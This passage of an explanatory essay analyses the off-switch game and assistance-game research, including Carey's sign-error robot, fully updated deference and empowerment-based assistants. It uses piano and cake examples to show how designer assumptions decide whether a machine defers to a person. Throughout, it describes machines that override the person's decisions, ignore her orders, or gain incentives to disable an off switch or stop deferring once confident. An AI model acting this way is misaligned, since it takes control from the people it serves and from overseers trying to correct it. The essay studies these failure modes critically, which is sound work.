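In the last two rows, the machine sells the piano without asking. Because the possible gain and loss are equal, the machine asks her only if it expects her answer to be right more often than its own best guess. With a prior of 60%, the switch between asking and not asking comes between a β of 24 and a β of 25.

The table below shows how three designers' machines would treat the same woman if she would in fact answer correctly every time.

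| Designer's settings | The machine's policy | If she would be glad to see the piano go | If she would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 60%, β = 10 | Ask | Sells it | Keeps it |
| Prior 60%, β = 40 | Sell without asking | Sells it | Sells it |
| Prior 30%, β = 40 | Never raise the subject | Keeps it | Keeps it |

Reading across a row applies the first test, and reading down a column applies the second. The two numbers that the designer supplies determine whether the person has any say in what happens to the piano. The outcome depends entirely on her under the first designer's settings and not at all under the other two, although each machine's only aim is to serve her.

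Sometimes a machine shouldn't consult the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Nobody would want the car to offer the toddler an off switch, because a toddler has a limited capacity to reason. For that reason, they add, the argument clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

Many people fall between the toddler and the rational adult. A man in the early stages of dementia may tell the machine to leave his piano alone. A doctor could estimate how often he misjudges such decisions, which would help to set β. But many people think he is entitled to keep his own piano even if keeping it is a mistake. The off-switch game can't represent that view, because it treats his decision only as evidence about which outcome is better for him. Once the machine rates its own evidence as better, the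 game provides no further reason to let him decide. A designer who believes people have a right to make some mistakes has to add that right separately.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the game to any belief about the action's value and any pattern of error. They let the person be more reliable about good actions than about bad ones, or the other way round. The machine's estimate of the value of asking is then

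[P(good) × P(she agrees, if good) × average benefit] − [P(bad) × P(she agrees, if bad) × average harm]

In the piano example, the machine can, oddly, consult a woman it treats as easily persuaded but sell a cautious woman's piano without asking her. Suppose the designer assumes that the first woman agrees to every sale she would be glad of and to 60% of those she would regret. Asking her is worth 6 − 2.4 = 3.6, which is more than the 2 from selling without asking, so the machine asks. The designer assumes that the second woman never agrees to a sale she would regret but refuses 70% of those she would be glad of. Asking her is worth only 1.8, so the machine sells her piano without asking.

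The designer's assumption about the second woman contains a value judgement, because it treats most of her refusals as mistakes. Her refusals would look the same if she were attached to her belongings, but then they wouldn't be mistakes, and selling the piano would never have been worth 10 to her. As Wängberg and colleagues observe, even a robot built to benefit someone has no incentive to let her decide if it calculates that she is too irrational to know what is good for her.

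A designer might try to avoid this by making the machine extremely unsure of everything, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. Few customers would keep a household robot that asked permission before dusting as well as before selling a piano. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who programs a robot for an unknown customer and knows only how preferences vary across customers, for instance from market research. The robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the true uncertainty. Beyond that point, more uncertainty made it more likely to wait for the customer but less useful to her, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

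### When the designer's assumptions contain an error

The theorem assumes that the robot starts with the right prior over what the action is worth. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (CIRL is the original name for the assistance game), replies that a machine needs an off switch mainly for occasions when an assumption like this is wrong. According to Carey, the guarantee requires both a correct prior and a correct parameterisation of the reward, meaning the formula that relates what the machine is unsure about to the value of outcomes.

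His simplest game shows the effect of a single wrong sign. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. Only the human knows θ. The human tells the robot which action to take, and the robot treats the order as evidence about θ.

There is a 10% chance that the programmers typed a plus instead of the minus. A robot with this error values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human orders. The robot starts with a correct prior over θ and updates it properly, but nothing it can learn about θ would change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the formula is wrong and θ is 1, the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases can contribute at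 most 1.9, and the human's expected payoff is negative whatever strategy she follows.

Carey chose the numbers to make the game a losing one, and a real error might do less damage. If the designer of the piano machine sets the prior at 90% when the true figure is 60%, and β at 10, the machine sells without asking. The average household still gains 2, but it would have gained 6 if the machine had asked a rational owner. Both examples still undermine the defence that a person can correct whatever the designer of these machines got wrong. She can do so only if the error leaves the machine unsure enough to defer to her.

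The sign error also makes it harder to say that such a machine defers to its designer, because no designer wanted the outcome worth −50. The robot fails the first test because it ignores what the person wants, and it responds to its designer only by running the designer's code.

Carey would like a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers can verify and which works even if the programmers have made large errors elsewhere. The machine should also have no incentive to remove or ignore the module. He thinks researchers could describe such a system within an assistance game. The module would stop the machine when the person decided to, regardless of what it had inferred about her, so it would protect her from mistakes in the prior, the human model and the hypothesis space. It would protect her only from actions she notices in time, and the machine could sell a piano before she noticed.

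### Learning until there is nothing left to ask

Even a machine with no errors may stop deferring as it learns. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, a page on a website that explains AI alignment, sets out this objection. An uncertain machine might accept shutdown because people know something about its proper goal that it doesn't. But it would do better still to observe people until it had learned what they know. After that, it would learn nothing new from their wish to shut it down.

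The off-switch game hides this problem because its only source of information is the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if other sources exist, the robot may have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

In the piano example, a single remark can be enough to stop the machine from asking. The machine starts with a prior of 60% that she would be glad to see the piano go. With a β of 10, it calculates a 73% chance that she will answer correctly, and it would ask her. Then she complains that the piano takes up half the room. If the designer assumed that this remark is four times as likely from someone who would be glad to see it go, the probability rises to 86%. Selling at once is then worth 7.1 and asking is worth 5.9, so the machine sells the piano without asking her.

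If the machine assumes she is rational, asking is never worse than acting, but its advantage shrinks as the machine becomes more certain, from 1.4 at 86% to 0.1 at 99%. If we also subtract 1 for each interruption, as in the earlier painting example, the machine stops asking once it is more than 90% sure.

This objection matters mainly when the machine has become sure of something false. When the machine is right, deferring less can still serve the person. People don't want a friend to ask them the same question for the tenth time, and a parent who ignores a toddler's wish to be left alone forever is still serving the toddler. Whether the machine becomes sure of something false depends on its model of human behavior, since a wrong model can make it more confident in a false belief as data accumulate.

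Suppose the machine in the cake example could lock the cake away, which is worth 10 if the woman wants to be healthy and −10 if she wants cake. After a hundred evenings, a machine with model B assigns a 94.4% probability to her wanting to be healthy. It will consult her only if it estimates that her answer is more than 94.4% likely to be right. But model B assumes that she gives in to temptation, and a designer who accepted that assumption would probably expect her to protest when the machine locks the cake away. So the assumption that led the machine to its conclusion also gives it a reason to discount her protest.

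Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Russell's centre at Berkeley. The blog post illustrates it with an AI built to optimize human preferences. The AI plans to cover the universe in paperclips of humanity's favourite colour, and is unsure only what that colour is. A machine may always have something left to be unsure about, because new choices keep coming, but this one could ask about colours for ever without asking whether anyone wanted paperclips. If a machine's hypothesis space excludes the right answer, more uncertainty within that space won't make it defer on the point that matters.

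### What newer guarantees assume about the person

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let the robot learn about a person's preferences before it decides whether to defer to her. In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message to a player without it. Here the person sends the robot comparisons, for instance between risottos with different amounts of butter, and the robot estimates her utility function from them. It then proposes a new recipe and either makes it, sticks with her usual one or lets her choose.

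Benavoli and colleagues model the person as boundedly rational. She compares two options as if someone had added a random error to the value of each, so she is reliable when one option is much better and close to guessing when the two are similar. They prove that if the robot has no uncertainty about her utility function, deferring to her is never its best choice. If the robot is uncertain, whether deferring is best depends on how large its uncertainty is compared with her errors.

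Benavoli and colleagues checked this with 1,000 simulated utility functions and 30 noisy comparisons for each. A robot that kept only its single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network does, never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty, even roughly, sometimes did. The researchers conclude that designers shouldn't build such systems on models that ignore uncertainty. The usual reward model for a language model gives each answer a single score, so a machine that acted directly on those scores would have no reason to defer to anyone who makes mistakes.

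Sending messages may also burden the person, for example by taking her time. In that case a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a person who values the off switch shouldn't penalize her own messages to the robot. A robot that defers needs one more message from her, so a company that trains its assistants to spare customers the effort of replying should expect the assistants to defer less.

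These results assume that the person reports her preferences honestly, and that both sides know the prior and how large her errors typically are. Benavoli and colleagues admit that the prior is unlikely to be common knowledge in practice, and they would like to study priors that inherently favour deferring. Such a prior would no longer be a plain estimate of what people want, because the designer would be deciding in advance that people should have a say more often than the evidence calls for. The designer could state this value judgement openly, and most users would probably welcome it.

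In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, changing the robot's model of the human makes its prior irrelevant. The first robot assumes that the human builds as if she were alone. The second models, in turn, a human who builds alone, a robot that interprets her moves literally, a human who chooses her moves with that literal robot in mind, and finally itself, interpreting that human's moves. A block at the side then means one shape and a block on top means the other, so the human can get either shape whatever the robot's prior.

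Under the second test, changing the prior from 1% to 99% does not affect what the second robot builds, but replacing its human model with the first robot's affects it a great deal, so the designer's influence has moved from the prior to the human model.

The new human model requires the person to be almost perfectly rational and to choose moves that reveal her goal. The possible goals must be on a known list, each must have its own set of revealing moves, and she must lose nothing by making those moves. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac limit their proof to games that meet these conditions.

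We can use their example to work out what happens to someone who doesn't send signals. Suppose the robot's prior gives a 30% probability to the "side" shape, for which only a side block is good, and 70% to the "either" shape, for which both moves are good. Someone who wants the "either" shape and isn't signalling picks a move at random.

| How often she gets the shape she wants | Wants the "side" shape | Wants the "either" shape | Average, if the prior is accurate |
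|---|---|---|---|
| First robot | Never | Always | 70% |
| Second robot, person who signals | Always | Always | 100% |
| Second robot, person who doesn't signal | Always | Half the time | 65% |

For people who don't signal, the second robot does slightly worse on average because it reads meaning into moves that had none. In response to a similar worry, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say that such a robot is more responsive to human cues even when its model of the human is inaccurate, which gives people more control over the result. The table supports this. Someone who wants the "side" shape cannot get it with the first robot, while anyone who knows what the moves mean can get either shape with the second. A designer who cares about control should choose the second robot and teach people the signals, but one who cares only about average results must first find out how many people will use them.

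### Influence, control and the right to correct

Following an instruction requires interpreting it. A woman who tells a new assistant to book somewhere nice for Friday relies on the assistant's idea of "nice", which comes from upbringing, training and earlier employers. People would still say the assistant is deferring to her rather than to a former employer. By the same reasoning, a machine can interpret a person's instructions using its designer's assumptions and still defer to that person.

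The comparison is fair, but it also shows that deference requires being open to correction. If the restaurant is too loud, the woman can say so, and a good assistant will change the booking and revise his idea of what she means by "nice". The piano machine can revise its estimate of what she wants, but if β is fixed it can't revise its estimate of how far to trust her. The assistant also works for one person, whereas a company that sets β at 40 does so for every customer. If the company makes money from second-hand pianos, it may have chosen that value for its own benefit.

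Another reply is that influence differs from control. A designer influences a decision if a different design could have changed the result, but controls it, in the sense that matters here, if the design settles the result whatever the person wants. The designer who sets β at 10 influences what happens to the piano, because the machine asks the woman only as a result of that setting, but her answer decides the matter. Similarly, a parent who teaches a child to think before spending influences all the child's later purchases without controlling any of them. On this account, failing the second test doesn't show that a machine serves its designer unless the machine also fails the first.

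This is a good answer to the claim that any designer assumption defeats deference. But it doesn't help the designer who sets β at 40, because that machine sells the piano whatever the owner wants. The designer may never have thought about pianos and may sincerely want the owner to decide, but that makes no difference to the owner. She also can't easily tell which kind of machine she has, because until the sale, a machine that will sell the piano without asking her behaves the same as one that won't sell it.

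The person would be in a much stronger position if she could inspect and correct the machine's model of her. Suppose the machine showed her its estimate that she is right about her own belongings 56% of the time, and she could change this to 95%. The designer's figure would then be only a default. With a prior of 60%, the corrected machine would ask before selling, and two machines whose designers chose different defaults would treat her the same way once she had corrected both.

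For this to work, the machine must treat the correction as an instruction. If it treats the correction as more evidence from someone who is right 56% of the time, its estimate of her reliability will hardly change. So the right to correct has to be separate from the inference, like Carey's shutdown module. The designer must also decide who has this right, since the toddler shouldn't be able to set his own reliability to 95%.

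The woman with the cake could use such a right to bind herself. In the morning she might tell the machine to ignore what she says about cake after eight in the evening. If it obeyed, it would be overruling her on her own authority rather than because an engineer chose model B. But in the evening she could use the same right to cancel the instruction. The designer could favour her morning plan by making changes take effect only the next morning, or her evening wish for cake by making them take effect at once. She could choose the rule herself, but the designer would still have to decide which rule applies until she does, and most people never change a default.

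Few people would read a human model even if they could, and little of a large neural network is readable. Inspection is more realistic with language-model systems that write their guesses as code or state the trade-offs they assume. The machine could also show the person only the assumptions that would change what it is about to do. In the piano example, it could tell her in one sentence that it plans to sell without asking because it doubts that she knows what she wants.

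### Assistance without inferred preferences

Given the problems with inferring preferences, a designer could instead build a machine that helps people without doing so. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes an assistant that aims to increase a person's empowerment, a measure of how much their actions affect what happens later. The paper compares this assistant to a good parent, who helps a child make decisions that matter without prescribing the best outcome in advance.

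The measure is the mutual information between what the person does now and the state of the world later, or how much her action reveals about the future. Suppose a woman stands in a hall with four doors, two of them blocked by boxes. If she is equally likely to take either open door, her choice carries one bit of information about where she will end up. If the assistant moves the boxes and she is then equally likely to take any of the four, her choice carries two bits. The assistant therefore has a reason to move the boxes even if it hasn't inferred which room she wants.

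The researchers tested the method on simulated people. In one task, the simulated person had to reach a goal in a small grid while the assistant moved obstacles one step at a time. The new method learned more slowly than an earlier empowerment method with two obstacles, but clearly outperformed it with more. They also tested the method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game, with a program that imitated human players.

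| Overcooked kitchen | Empowerment | Inferred rewards | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

In the cramped room, the assistant that tried to infer rewards scored well below one that moved at random. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the empowering assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another onion, although a second pot was nearly full. It followed the human's lead without a model of what the human wanted. This is encouraging, but the method hasn't yet been tested with real people, and the scores are based on dishes that everyone agrees the players should make.

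The designer of such an assistant doesn't have to say which of a person's actions are mistakes, but still has to make other judgements, including which options count. The assistant measures what the researchers call effective empowerment, which depends on how the person behaves. If the woman in the hall always takes the same door, her action carries no information, however many other doors are open. If she takes one door nine times out of ten and a second door otherwise, her action carries about half a bit, compared with a full bit if she took each equally often. By this measure, someone with settled habits has less power than someone who wavers, and the assistant gains nothing by keeping open an exit the person has never used, though plenty of people would pay to keep one.

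Keeping people's options open can also conflict with their goals. The paper gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer places to go on holiday. Nobody wants an assistant that discourages having a child for that reason. To prevent this, a designer must give some weight to the family's goals, and so needs a way to learn what they are.

The researchers connect empowerment to people getting what they want by proving that, over a long enough horizon, greater empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for people's average reward. But the proof assumes that people are noisily rational and that their reward functions follow a uniform distribution over the possible states of the world. The argument that the assistant helps people therefore depends on a prior and a human model, even though the assistant's code contains neither. The guarantee also covers only an average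 over all those reward functions, so it doesn't ensure that any particular person gets what they want.

Someone must also decide whom to empower. The paper warns designers to take care with this choice because power has historically been distributed unequally. It also notes that changing one sign would produce a machine that reduces a person's empowerment, which a politician could use against opponents. The problem can arise even between two flatmates, if clearing one person's path means piling the boxes in front of the other's door.

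The woman who eats cake would find this assistant easier to live with than one that had concluded she was unwell or weak-willed. It would keep both cake and fruit within reach and leave the choice to her. But if she asked it to lock the cake away every evening, it would have a reason to refuse, because locking the cupboard would remove an option she regularly chooses.
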